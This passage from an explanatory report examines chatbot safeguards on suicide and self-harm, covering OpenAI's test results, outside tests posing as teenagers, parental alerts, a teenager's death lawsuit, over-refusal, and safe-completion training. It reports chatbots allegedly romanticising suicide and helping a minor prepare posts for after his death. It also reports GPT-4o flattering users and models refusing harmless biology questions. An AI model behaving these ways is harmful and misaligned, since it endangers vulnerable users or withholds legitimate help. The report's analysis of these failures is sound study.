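| The Raines' lawsuit, 26 August 2025 | OpenAI's age prediction, in early rollout by 18 December 2025 | 114 days or less | Added a control that applies the rules for minors |
| The Raines' lawsuit, 26 August 2025 | OpenAI's Trusted Contact, 7 May 2026 | 254 days | Added a control around the model, for adults who opt in |

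## Do the added safeguards work?

In OpenAI's own tests, the retrained ChatGPT answers difficult messages about suicide much better than it did in August 2025. There is less evidence on the safeguards outside the model, such as parental controls and age estimation, and it is less favourable. Published checks of the parental alerts found them late or missing, and OpenAI does not appear to have released figures on how many families use parental controls or how often it misjudges a user's age. Nobody has shown that any of the new safeguards changed the number of deaths.

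### OpenAI's evaluation of October 2025

OpenAI published its main evaluation on 27 October 2025, when it announced the retraining. It compared the GPT-5 version of 15 August with the one it deployed on 3 October, using more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each of three subjects. Automated graders decided whether the replies complied with OpenAI's guides to good and bad answers. Separately, psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies and compared the new model with GPT-4o. OpenAI also estimated how much the rate of bad replies had fallen in real use.

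| Subject | Compliant replies, August version | Compliant replies, October version | Undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, as judged by clinicians | Estimated fall in non-compliant replies in real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% fewer | 65% |
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 27% | 92% | 39% fewer | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% fewer | About 80% |

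The two largest gains are probably inflated. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that OpenAI built its new tests on mental health and emotional reliance around cases its existing models handled badly. Choosing cases this way lowers the old model's score. Suppose a model fails on a random tenth of difficult conversations, and testers keep only the failures. The model scores zero on that set, but if testers ran the same model again, it would score about 90%. OpenAI's models do not fail purely at random, so much of the improvement may be real, but a rise from 27% to 92% overstates it by an unknown amount.

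Two older tests in the addendum are a more reliable guide. The share of acceptable replies rose from 87.4% to 93.3% on messages that expressed an intention to self-harm, and from 80.5% to 89% on requests for self-harm instructions. These are solid gains, but the October version still gave an unsafe answer to about one in nine of the hard requests for instructions.

The clinicians also saw less improvement than the automated graders. On emotional reliance, the graders' figures imply that bad replies fell from 50% to 3%, while the clinicians counted 42% fewer bad replies. Part of the gap may be because the clinicians compared the new model with GPT-4o, while the graders compared it with the August version of GPT-5. The clinicians may also have objected to replies that the graders passed.

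Clinicians reached the same verdict on a reply in 71% to 77% of cases, depending on the subject. That is more than the 50% expected from coin tosses, so they did share a standard. A score of 91% therefore measures how closely the model follows OpenAI's guides, on questions where qualified people often disagree about the best answer.

The estimates from real use don't rely on hand-picked cases, but OpenAI published only the relative falls in the failure rate. A 65% fall could be from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%. For suicide, the estimate also includes the effect of other safeguards OpenAI was adding at the time, so the fall cannot be attributed to the retraining alone.

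OpenAI tested long conversations separately because GPT-4o had done much worse in multi-turn conversations. It built a new set of long conversations from real situations, again choosing those most likely to go wrong, and estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable. But OpenAI did not say in its announcement how long the conversations were, and Adam Raine's went on for months.

### From a test score to a failure rate

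How often a chatbot fails in ordinary use depends on how common hard cases are, so a score on hard cases is not enough to calculate it. For example, a model that gives bad replies in 9% of hard conversations about suicide and 0.1% of easier ones would fail in about 0.2% of them overall if one in a hundred were hard. If one in five were hard, it would fail in about 1.9%, nearly ten times as often.

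In its notes on GPT-5.1, OpenAI likewise relies on measurements of live conversations to judge how common a problem is. Tests on hard cases can still show whether one version is better than another, as long as the conversations and the grader stay the same.

In July 2026 OpenAI published an estimate that comes closer to ordinary use. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, it sampled past ChatGPT conversations from users who let the company use their data, removed the last reply from each, and had the new model write a replacement. It then labelled the new replies automatically. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) estimates that about 0.02% of replies would break the company's rules on mental health, down from 0.03% for GPT-5.5. When OpenAI checked the method on GPT-5.5, its estimates were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, and by more for rare problems.

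The commentary *GPT-5.6 The System Card* supports this approach, arguing that typical performance matters more than what a determined user can extract. The argument is good for hateful language, where the harm depends largely on how often it appears, but weaker for suicide, because the danger is concentrated in a tiny share of conversations.

The 0.02% rate is also a share of all replies, most of them about recipes, homework or code, rather than of replies in risky conversations. It would amount to 200,000 bad replies in every billion. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that only 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The two figures come from different models and definitions, so their ratio would be meaningless, but they are close enough to show that a tiny share of all replies could be a large share of the replies to people in serious trouble. The simulation also replaces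 only the last reply, so it doesn't test whether the conversation would have gone better with the new model from the start.

Even an exact failure rate would not measure the safeguards' effect on deaths, because none of these tests followed people after the conversation ended. A reply can follow every rule without helping the reader, and one bad reply to someone in crisis may matter more than hundreds of good ones.

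### Newer models, and a setback in August 2026

OpenAI has since made its tests of long conversations more realistic. In the newer version, a simulated user in distress responds to what the model writes, so each conversation can develop differently. The score is the share of all the model's replies that stay within the rules. In August 2026 OpenAI also published separate results for the stricter rules that apply to teenagers. The table gives the scores from *GPT-5.6* (2026), OpenAI's safety report on that month's ChatGPT update.

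| Model | Self-harm, hard conversations | Self-harm, simulated users | Self-harm, rules for under-18s | Eating disorders, rules for under-18s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84.6% | 81.6% | No score given | No score given |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 84.4% | 83.9% | 95.8% | 63.7% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | 87.5% | 85.2% | 98.2% | 65.7% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June 2026 | 93.7% | 96.7% | 97.7% | 63.5% |
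| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | 93.4% | 90.1% | 98.7% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August 2026 | 93.2% | 91.1% | 97.7% | 81.0% |

OpenAI warns against comparing these scores with those in older reports, because it keeps changing the tests and the graders. Within the table, self-harm scores improved greatly with the June update, but the August models lost part of that gain. In tests with simulated users, the share of unsafe replies rose from 3.3% for the June model to 9.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a conversation with 20 replies, that is about two unsafe ones on average, up from fewer than one.

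The company called this a statistically significant regression but released the model anyway, because an experiment with real users had shown no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm. It promised to investigate why the two results differed. The experiment is relevant evidence, and the simulations leave out the classifiers and other protections that surround the model in ChatGPT. But conversations about suicide are so rare that only a very large experiment can detect a change in them, and the safety report does not give this one's size.

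The scores for teenagers are high for self-harm but much lower for eating disorders, where even the August models broke the rules in about one in five hard cases. OpenAI's retraining in October 2025 covered three other subjects, although eating disorders can be fatal and many people who have them are teenagers.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model, released on 3 September 2026, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories of rules for under-18s, with the biggest gains on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous challenges. It also reports significant gains in conversations where no single message reveals that the user may be in danger, as in Sewell Setzer's last exchange on Character.AI.

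These results are encouraging, but the August setback shows that a company's models can become less safe even if it loosens no rules. The company has to train each new model to behave safely, and a release that is better in most respects can be worse in one. A good score in autumn 2025 therefore doesn't guarantee that the model a teenager uses a year later will be as safe.

### Researchers posing as teenagers

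OpenAI wrote the rules, chose the conversations and built the graders for all of these tests. Outsiders have used different standards and found less favorable results. The best-known outside tests come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), the campaign group that also estimated how many sexual images of children Grok had produced.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Friend* (2025) tested ChatGPT with GPT-4o and was published on 6 August 2025, before any of the new safeguards. Researchers posed as vulnerable teenagers and asked about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. They repeated their questions on a larger scale and classified more than half of 1,200 replies as dangerous. The Associated Press reviewed over three hours of the conversations and reported, in a story carried by PBS as *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide*,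 that ChatGPT typically warned the supposed teenagers against risky behaviour and then gave them detailed, personalised plans for it. Many of these replies would have passed a test that checked only for a warning.

In October 2025 CCDH published a comparison of GPT-5 and GPT-4o, in which it gave both models the same 120 prompts on suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and drug use. GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 63 of them and GPT-4o to 52, according to a news report reproduced on pslhub, a patient safety site. Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* reports that GPT-5 also encouraged the user to continue in 99% of the harmful exchanges.

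CCDH blamed a change in how OpenAI trains its models. GPT-4o was trained to either comply or refuse. GPT-5 is trained to give as much help as the rules allow while leaving out the harmful part, which OpenAI calls safe completion. MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025) summarises CCDH's conclusion that safe completion prevents unsafe answers less effectively than refusal did. If that is right, a method meant to reduce over-refusal also allowed more harmful answers.

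The comparison is too small to settle this. If each model had received a separate set of 120 prompts, chance alone would have produced a gap of 11 or more answers about 15% of the time. Both models received the same prompts, so the result would be stronger evidence if they mostly failed on the same ones. It is also unclear whether CCDH tested the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI deployed on 3 October, 11 days before the findings came out.

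CCDH and OpenAI also disagree about what counts as harm. GPT-5 wrote a fictional suicide note addressed to parents, which GPT-4o had refused to do, and CCDH counts this as a failure. OpenAI's policy is to help adults with such fiction but refuse teenagers, so the note could be acceptable unless there was reason to think the user was a teenager.

Both tests are now a limited guide to ChatGPT because OpenAI has replaced the models, but they are useful as a baseline. Anyone who still has the 120 prompts could run them on the current models, from an adult's account and a teenager's, to see how much has changed by a standard that OpenAI did not write.

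The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) also examined how OpenAI handles user complaints. In autumn 2025 it reported 20 harmful replies through the company's own channel and got no response to 19 of the reports, according to its *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. OpenAI may have read the reports it did not answer, but without a reply, a user who reported ChatGPT for giving a child dangerous advice could not have known whether anyone had seen the report.

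### Late alerts, and the figures OpenAI has not published

Published checks found ChatGPT's alerts to parents unreliable. Movieguide, a site that reviews films for families, relays a check in which ChatGPT did not always notify parents about a troubling conversation and sometimes took up to 24 hours to alert them. ChatGPT also sometimes made images after a parent had turned image generation off. It still discussed self-harm and eating disorders, though it had begun to suggest professional help.

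BrightCanary, which sells an app for monitoring children's phones, reported worse results. Its tester opened an account for an invented 13-year-old, set up the alerts and spent several weeks trying to trigger them with explicit statements about suicide. BrightCanary's *ChatGPT Safety Notifications* judges the system a failure. BrightCanary's *How to Use ChatGPT Parental Controls* describes one attempt in which repeated messages about imminent violence had triggered no alert after more than 48 hours.

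BrightCanary profits if parents distrust OpenAI's controls, and its test used a single invented child. OpenAI's reviewers may have recognised the account as a test, since a real teenager is unlikely to send one alarming message after another with no homework questions in between. That would only partly excuse the failure to send an alert. When OpenAI launched the alerts, it accepted that some would be false alarms so that it would not miss a real emergency, and on that principle it should have sent an alert here.

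These checks are also out of date. BrightCanary describes a version of ChatGPT that relied on the age users gave, so it probably did at least some of its testing before OpenAI introduced age prediction around the turn of the year. OpenAI has since expanded the alerts and may have made them faster. For adults, it aims to review possible Trusted Contact alerts in under an hour, but it does not appear to have published how often it does so.

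An alert helps only if the accounts are linked, the software flags the conversation, a reviewer agrees that the danger is serious, and the parent reads the message in time. Alerts can fail most of the time even if each step usually works. For example, if each step worked 80% of the time (a hypothetical figure), independently of the others, the parent would learn of the danger in time in about 41% of cases.

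The first step may be the weakest, because it depends on families choosing to link their accounts. OpenAI presumably knows how many families have done so, how many alerts it has sent, how many were false alarms and how long each alert took. It could publish these figures without revealing anything about an individual. California's annual reports will count referrals to crisis services rather than any of these.

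GPT-5.6 Sol followed the self-harm rules for under-18s in 98.7% of hard test cases, but those rules protect only users whom OpenAI treats as under 18. Users whose age is uncertain get the teenage version. Without figures on how often the age-prediction software wrongly classifies a teenager as an adult with high confidence, outsiders cannot estimate how many teenagers the stricter rules cover.

### The death of Mathias Habib

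Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Rabieh in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. By then OpenAI had retrained ChatGPT, launched parental alerts, written separate rules for teenagers and begun predicting users' ages. His father, Charbel Habib, is suing the company in San Francisco. Tech Justice Law (2026), one of the groups representing the family, announced the suit that October.

According to the complaint, Mathias started using ChatGPT in 2023 for schoolwork, photo captions and questions about faith. The family alleges that after he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius, the Roman emperor and Stoic philosopher, ChatGPT began acting as a philosophy mentor and, without being asked, led him towards the belief that life was suffering and death was freedom. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia", a Greek term for a life well lived, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions.

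According to The San Francisco Focal's summary of the lawsuit, Mathias began to express suicidal thoughts in late March and asked ChatGPT whether he should kill himself. The family alleges that it did not end the conversation or alert emergency services, and that it romanticised the deaths of ancient figures such as Seneca. On 22 April he told it he wanted to schedule social media posts to appear after his death, and it allegedly helped. The headline of the Lebanese broadcaster LBCI's *عائلة ماتياس حبيب تقاضي OpenAI بتهمة التسبب بوفاته* adds the family's claim that ChatGPT knew he was a minor.

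OpenAI does not appear to have responded publicly to these particular allegations, and no court has tested the family's account.

The case has joined the coordinated proceeding in San Francisco, which the family's lawyers say concerns the design of GPT-4o. But OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, so the replies in late March and April must have come from a later model. If the allegations are accurate, the problem persisted after the removal of the model that most of the earlier suits blame. OpenAI released the June update, which brought the largest improvement in its simulated conversations about self-harm, two months after Mathias died.

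His case also differs from Adam Raine's on causation. OpenAI has argued that Adam had thought about suicide for years before he used ChatGPT. The Habibs' lawyers describe Mathias as a healthy boy with no history of mental illness, and say a police investigation found no cause in his family or emotional life. If they are right, OpenAI loses one of its strongest arguments, though teenagers often hide suicidal thoughts.

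If the transcripts match the complaint, ChatGPT kept discussing suicide for weeks with a 15-year-old who had raised it explicitly, months after OpenAI had adopted rules for exactly that situation. This would show that the safeguards can fail, but not how often they do or whether they have saved other people, because a teenager who gets help in time has no reason to sue.

Some of the safeguards may never have applied to him. The alerts work only for linked accounts, and it is not publicly known whether the Habibs had linked theirs. His father told The San Francisco Focal that the family had not been worried about ChatGPT. OpenAI's records should show which model answered Mathias, whether the system treated him as a minor, and whether the software flagged his messages or a reviewer read them. If he was getting the adult version, the remedy is better age prediction. If ChatGPT was applying the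 rules for teenagers, those rules or the training behind them failed when he asked it directly whether he should die.

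## What does tightening cost, and why was some of it reversed?

If ChatGPT treated Mathias Habib as an adult, more cautious age prediction might have put him under the rules for teenagers, but it would also have put more adults under them. Most of the safeguards added since September 2025 have similar drawbacks, and companies have measured few of them. In their makers' tests, recent models rarely refuse harmless single questions about suicide. But nobody has published how many people stopped looking for help because a warning, a change of model or an alert deterred them.

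Within weeks of adding restrictions, OpenAI promised to relax them. It made ChatGPT warmer and committed to cutting needless refusals. But it shelved the erotic content it had promised adults, and retired GPT-4o, the model that many of the protesters wanted to keep.

### Who bears the cost

Age prediction wrongly restricts many adults, partly because they outnumber teenage users. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Financial Times, gives an error rate of about 10% in OpenAI's internal tests but no separate rates for adults and teenagers. If 10 million of 100 million users were under 18 and the software misjudged a tenth of each group, nine million adults would get the teenage version and one million teenagers would get the adult one. OpenAI's rule for uncertain cases increases the share of errors that affect adults.

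Particle.news' *OpenAI Puts ChatGPT 'Adult Mode' on Hold Indefinitely* reports that adults complained after the rollout began in January 2026 because the software had misjudged them as teenagers. They can correct the error by proving their age. Until they do, they get the teenage version of ChatGPT, which may refuse to help a novelist with a scene about suicide. A 17-year-old who writes the same kind of fiction can't lift the restriction until they turn 18.

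Alerting a parent puts some teenagers in danger. A teenager may be suicidal because of violence at home, or because they are gay and expect their parents to throw them out. The alert doesn't quote the conversation, but the parent learns that something is wrong and may ask about it. OpenAI's reviewers know little about the family beyond what the teenager has typed. The teenager can stop the alerts only by unlinking the accounts, and the parent learns of that too.

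OpenAI would rather send parents a false alert than stay silent, which is probably right for most families. This is much less clearly right when the parent is the threat, and even a correct alert can do harm in those cases. OpenAI does not appear to have published any follow-up on what happened in families after an alert.

Some critics think that adults have had too little protection. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens in August 2026, the technology writer Mike Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, called the launch an admission that the company could switch off harmful features and chose to leave them on for adults. He has a point about some of the rules, since few adults would lose anything valuable if ChatGPT stopped implying that it had feelings for them. But the teenage version also restricts subjects that adults have good reasons to discuss, so giving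 it to everyone would cause the kind of refusals that other users were already protesting about.

### The protests of September 2025

The change that angered users most that September was routing, in which ChatGPT switched models on users of all ages without telling them. Belanger (2025) reported in *Critics slam OpenAI's parental controls while users rage* that most of the loudest replies to OpenAI's post on X announcing parental controls were about routing instead. Many of the people complaining paid for a subscription to choose a particular model, and they could not turn the routing off.

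Nick Turley's explanation of the router a few days earlier had not calmed the protesters. One asked OpenAI to let adults "freely discuss topics", since the company already distinguished them from minors. Belanger quotes Yahoo Tech, which compared the experience to watching television with the parental controls locked on in a house without children. *OpenAI rolls out safety routing system, parental controls on ChatGPT*, a news article from around the same time, reports that many experts and users welcomed the changes and that OpenAI had given itself 120 days to adjust them.

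Angry replies to a company's post aren't a representative sample of its users, and they don't show how often the router interrupted harmless conversations. OpenAI could have counted these cases but does not appear to have published a figure. Part of the complaint was still valid however often this happened, because a company that sells access to one model shouldn't switch customers to another without telling them. A short notice would not have weakened the safeguard.

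The complaint about tone is harder to judge. GPT-4o was agreeable and quick to answer, while the reasoning models that took over were more careful. The change may have felt like a rebuke to someone in the middle of a painful conversation. But users may have been attached to GPT-4o partly because it flattered them, and OpenAI was trying to reduce that flattery. We can't tell from their disappointment whether what they lost had been good for them.

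### Strangers reading chats, and proof of age

Users often confide in a chatbot because no person will see what they write. Human review ends that privacy, since a member of OpenAI's staff may read what a teenager, or an adult who has named a trusted contact, wrote about suicide. If this makes users more guarded, the software will have less to detect, and the alerts could become less effective.

Dropping human review would be worse, however, because the classifiers make mistakes and every false alarm would go straight to a parent or friend.

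Some protesters also objected to age checks, which Belanger describes as invasive. An adult wrongly estimated to be a minor must either submit a selfie or an identity document and trust OpenAI's and Persona's promises about it, or accept a restricted product. The adults who value their privacy most are therefore the most likely to stay under rules meant for children.

Parents had the opposite complaint. Belanger quotes a self-described parent of a 12-year-old, who called the controls "useless settings" and wanted to see which topics a child discussed, but not the messages themselves. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, objected that the controls put the burden on parents, many of whom don't know their children use ChatGPT.

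### What to tell someone who is suicidal

In September 2025, more than two dozen suicide prevention experts, including clinicians, researchers and people who had been suicidal themselves, published an open letter to OpenAI. They credited the company with some progress but, Belanger reports, wanted ChatGPT to repeatedly tell users who express an intention to harm themselves "I'm a machine" and always encourage them to confide in someone they trust. They also wanted OpenAI to connect users directly to crisis services and help pay for those services.

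Some people live with suicidal thoughts for years, but the letter says that the most dangerous crises typically pass within 24 to 48 hours. Contact with another person during those hours can keep someone alive until the danger recedes. On this view, a chatbot that holds a person's attention all night does harm even if every reply is kind, because the person might have called someone in that time. Adam Raine's case fits this worry closely, since ChatGPT allegedly discouraged him from leaving a sign for his family to find.

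Christine Yu Moutier, the chief medical officer of the American Foundation for Suicide Prevention, signed the letter and cited a study of helplines such as 988, the American crisis line. The helplines helped 98% of callers, and 88% believed that the call had averted a likely or planned suicide attempt. These figures are evidence that calling helps, but they cover only people who had decided to call and were alive to answer questions afterwards. They don't measure whether a chatbot's referral leads people to call. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times.

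The opposing view, reflected in OpenAI's rules on suicide, is that flatly refusing to talk, or giving a phone number and saying nothing more, can leave a person more alone than before. This is plausible because many young people who consult a chatbot about their feelings tell nobody that they do so, and a refusal might end the only conversation they were having about those feelings.

Research on asking people about suicide gives this side some support. Clinicians long feared that the question itself might plant the idea. *Evaluating Iatrogenic Risk of Youth Suicide Screening Programs* (Gould et al., 2005) tested this on 2,342 high school students in New York State, randomly giving some a survey with questions about suicide and the rest a survey without them. Two days later, those asked about suicide were no more distressed or suicidal than the others. Dazzi and colleagues (2014) reviewed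 13 studies of adolescents and adults, and none found a statistically significant increase in suicidal thoughts after such questions.

This is good evidence that a chatbot should ask directly about suicidal thoughts rather than shut down whenever a user mentions suicide. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 reports, as an improvement, that the model asks users more often whether they are having such thoughts.

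But this research applies only partly to chatbots. The students answered a few fixed questions, once, in a study run by people who could respond to a worrying answer. A chatbot may discuss suicide with the same person every night for months, in words that nobody has checked and with nobody ready to step in. Evidence that a question is safe doesn't show that a long conversation is. It also doesn't show that refusal does harm, because none of the participants received a refusal. No published experiment appears to have compared what users did after a refusal, a referral and a supportive conversation.

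There is no direct evidence that repeatedly reminding users they are talking to software helps them. The reminder could matter a great deal to someone whose chatbot claims to be a real person, as Megan Garcia says her son's did. Other users already know they are talking to software and may have chosen it for that reason. A reminder just as they admit to wanting to die could sound dismissive.

The experts and OpenAI disagree less than the argument suggests. In Belanger's account of the letter, the experts do not ask ChatGPT to end the conversation, and OpenAI's rules require referrals to crisis services. They differ mainly over how hard the chatbot should push a user to talk to another person, and how long it should keep talking if the user won't. The experts have the better case when a user is in immediate danger, because then a few hours matter and talking to software is a poor substitute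 for company. For someone who feels low and has never told anyone, an answer that keeps the subject open seems more likely to help, though nobody has tested this with chatbots.

### How often recent models refuse harmless requests

The measured rate of over-refusal on suicide is now very low. In the same system card, Anthropic reports testing Claude Fable 5.1 on single questions about suicide and self-harm in seven languages, and on longer conversations with a simulated user. It ran both tests once with no system prompt and once with the system prompt used in its own app.

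| Claude Fable 5.1, suicide and self-harm | Without a system prompt | With the app's system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless questions refused | 0% | 0.45% |
| Safe replies to risky single questions | 99.30% | 100% |
| Longer conversations handled appropriately throughout | 60% | 94% |

The stricter instructions made the model refuse about one harmless question in 220, while the share of longer conversations that went wrong fell from 40% to 6%. Those two percentages have wide margins of error (14 and 7 percentage points), but the drop is much larger than either. If these figures carried over to real use, few people would object to that many refusals.

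They don't measure several downsides of tightening, however. Anthropic counts a refusal only when the model declines to engage, so a reply that answers the question after three paragraphs of warnings counts as a success. The test also uses questions that the company itself judged harmless. Most importantly, Anthropic ran it without the product's additional safeguards, which can block or divert a question that the model would have answered.

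In biology, that omission can be large. When Anthropic launched the previous version, Fable 5, in June 2026, the product passed questions on some topics to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) acknowledged that the company had tuned these safeguards conservatively and that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. It said they affected less than 5% of sessions on average.

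The safeguard affected a few users much more than the average. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that when Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, ran its tests, the older model took over on about 8% of tasks, mostly science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, found that nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions were refused. The safeguard may therefore have blocked most of the work a biologist wanted the model for.

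Anthropic loosened these safeguards within two months. It cut the biology blocks by about 85%, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), but still barred work that could serve both medicine and weapons, such as virology and toxicology. The company had acknowledged the drawback beforehand, and outsiders had measured it. Overcautious responses about suicide are harder to notice, because a person in distress who feels rejected may close the app, whereas a biologist whose question fails complains or tries another model.

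*RefusalBench* (2026) put 12 harmless biology prompts to several models, five times each. Claude Opus 4.7 refused in 91.7% of the trials and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 41.7%. Twelve prompts are too few for a precise rate, but they are enough to show that over-refusal in biology had not disappeared. Refusal rates also depend heavily on how the prompts are framed. Across the whole test, which also included prompts that were not harmless, Amazon's Nova Pro refused 0.6% of the time under one framing and 86.7% under another. A low refusal rate under one framing is therefore weak evidence that a model can tell safe questions from dangerous ones.

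### Answering within limits

OpenAI's main technical attempt to reduce these drawbacks is safe completion, which it introduced with GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a question about setting off fireworks material from a distance. OpenAI's earlier model o3 fully answered a neutral, technical version of the question but refused a slightly blunter version that asked for the same information. OpenAI had trained o3 to judge the user's apparent intent, so the refusal depended on phrasing, and an attacker could avoid it by wording the question like an engineer.

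Safe completion shifts the judgement from the question to the answer. The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests something else. In the next stage of training, it writes its own replies, and two other models score each reply between 0 and 1. One score, *s*, measures how well the reply keeps to the safety policy. The other, *h*, measures how much it helps the user, either by doing what they asked or by supporting their wellbeing and goals in another way. The reward is the product of the two:

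*r* = *h* × *s*

A dangerous answer scores 0 overall, however useful it is, because *s* is 0. A bare refusal is safe, but its overall score is low because *h* is close to 0. The model therefore scores highest by giving the most helpful reply the policy allows. For example, a refusal that offers good alternatives might score 0.6 for help and 1 for safety, which gives 0.6 overall.

The formula can reward minor violations. A perfectly helpful reply with a minor violation, scored 0.7 for safety, would earn 0.7 overall and score higher than that safe refusal. These scores are invented, and OpenAI can reduce the problem by giving violations low safety scores. But the method still allows some safety to be traded for helpfulness, and the result depends on how the scoring models treat borderline cases.

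To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, one with safe completion and one with refusal training. The test used about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT traffic. On questions that could serve good or bad ends, safe completion made the answers safer and slightly more helpful. It did slightly worse than refusal training on openly malicious requests, though the researchers think the extra failures were mostly mild. Human reviewers who had not read OpenAI's policy also compared the two versions on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion replies as safe, against 87% for refusal training. They found the safe-completion reply more helpful in 53% of cases and the refusal-trained reply more helpful in 30%.

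This well-designed comparison supports safe completion for the subjects it covered, which were wrongdoing, erotic content, hate and private information. The researchers reported no results for self-harm, where the danger often lies in the relationship that builds up over many replies. Because only one final answer was scored, safe completion could reduce harm in chemistry and still do badly with a teenager in despair. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's small comparison, which did cover self-harm, favoured refusal.

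To make refusals less abrupt, *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers their wording towards an explanation and constructive alternatives, without changing when the model refuses. When a user asks about suicide, this may suit both sides of the clinical dispute better than a general answer with some details removed, because the user would get a clear refusal of the dangerous request and a reason to keep talking to someone.

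### Altman's promise of 14 October 2025

Sam Altman announced the relaxation on X on 14 October 2025, 49 days after the Raines sued. He wrote that OpenAI had made ChatGPT quite restrictive to be careful about mental health, which had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without mental health problems. He said the company could now safely relax the restrictions in most cases because it had mitigated the serious mental health issues and had new tools. Within weeks, he said, users would be able to choose a personality closer to what they had liked about GPT-4o, and in December verified adults would be able to get erotica.

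Altman presented this as a matter of principle, saying OpenAI would "treat adult users like adults". The phrase, which Nolan (2025) takes up in *Sam Altman wants to 'treat adults like adults'*, echoes the September protests. The next day, Altman added that OpenAI was not loosening its policies on mental health. The plan was therefore narrower than many headlines implied, covering sexual content and the chatbot's manner but not the rules on suicide.

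Critics replied that OpenAI had not shown the problem to be under control. Steven Adler, who had led product safety work at the company, argued in The New York Times later that month that the public should not have to take OpenAI's word for this, and that the company should publish how common these crises were among its users and whether the numbers were falling. OpenAI had released its first estimate on 27 October but gave no earlier figures for comparison.

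The critics were right about the evidence, because nobody outside OpenAI could check Altman's claim when he made it. The test results OpenAI published 13 days later showed better answers, but they came from the stricter product, so they could not show that a warmer one would be as safe. People had liked GPT-4o for its warmth, which was hard to separate from the flattery OpenAI had spent months trying to remove.

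Altman still had a legitimate reason for relaxing the rules. If the new tools could identify the small group at risk, there was little case for restricting everyone else. But the tools were not ready. Age prediction reached most users only in early 2026, and a classifier that identifies minors does not help vulnerable adults.

### Adult content shelved, GPT-4o retired

OpenAI moved the launch of adult content from December to the first quarter of 2026, then put the plan on hold in late March with no new date. The company said it wanted long-term research on the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, as Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) also reports. According to TechSpot, the main reason was that OpenAI was refocusing on other products, which was also the explanation OpenAI had given for closing its video app Sora that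 week.

The Financial Times' reporting, as summarised by The Next Web, suggests that both explanations are incomplete. Engineers struggled to get models that had been trained to avoid sexual material to write it reliably. When they added such material to the training data, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that were hard to filter out. OpenAI's advisers warned of unhealthy attachment, and one feared a "sexy suicide coach". Some employees doubted that the project served the company's mission, and investors saw little profit and a large risk to its reputation. The age check was also wrong about one user in ten, which made these problems worse.

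Most of these problems existed when Altman made the promise, and OpenAI could have looked for them beforehand. The delay at least prevented a launch with a weak age check. In September 2026 the plan still had no date and the existing limits still applied, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o in August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, then restored it for paying subscribers after protests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would permanently retire the model two weeks later. It gave two reasons: GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now offered adjustable warmth and better support for creative work, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day.

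That percentage makes the loss look smaller than it was. Users on the free plan could not choose GPT-4o, so the figure could not show how many of them wanted it, and a thousandth of ChatGPT's users is still a great many people. OpenAI did not cite safety as a reason for retiring the model, although many families blamed it and it was at the centre of most of the lawsuits. In the same announcement, OpenAI promised to loosen the manner of the replacement models by reducing "unnecessary refusals and overly cautious or preachy responses".

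*Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that people were making their own substitutes days before the model's retirement. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that developers could still use the model through the API. People who reach it that way don't have ChatGPT's router, alerts or age prediction, so the retirement may have moved some of the most attached users to a setting with fewer safeguards.

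## How should a refusal threshold be set, and what goes wrong when harm sets it?

OpenAI tightened ChatGPT's safeguards after the Raines sued, then promised to relax them after users protested. It does not appear to have said either time how likely harm had to be before ChatGPT should refuse. Decision theory offers a simple rule for choosing that level, but the rule needs estimates of how bad a harmful answer would be and how bad a needless refusal would be. A company that changes the threshold only after visible harm or loud complaints will tend to get those estimates wrong.

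### A rule for when to refuse

Let *p* be the probability that answering a request does harm, *H* the cost of that harm, and *R* the cost of refusing someone whom the answer would not have harmed. Both costs must be in the same units. Answering has an expected cost of *p* × *H*. Refusing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *R*, because a refusal is a mistake only when the answer would have been harmless. The chatbot should therefore refuse when

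*pH* > (1 − *p*)*R*

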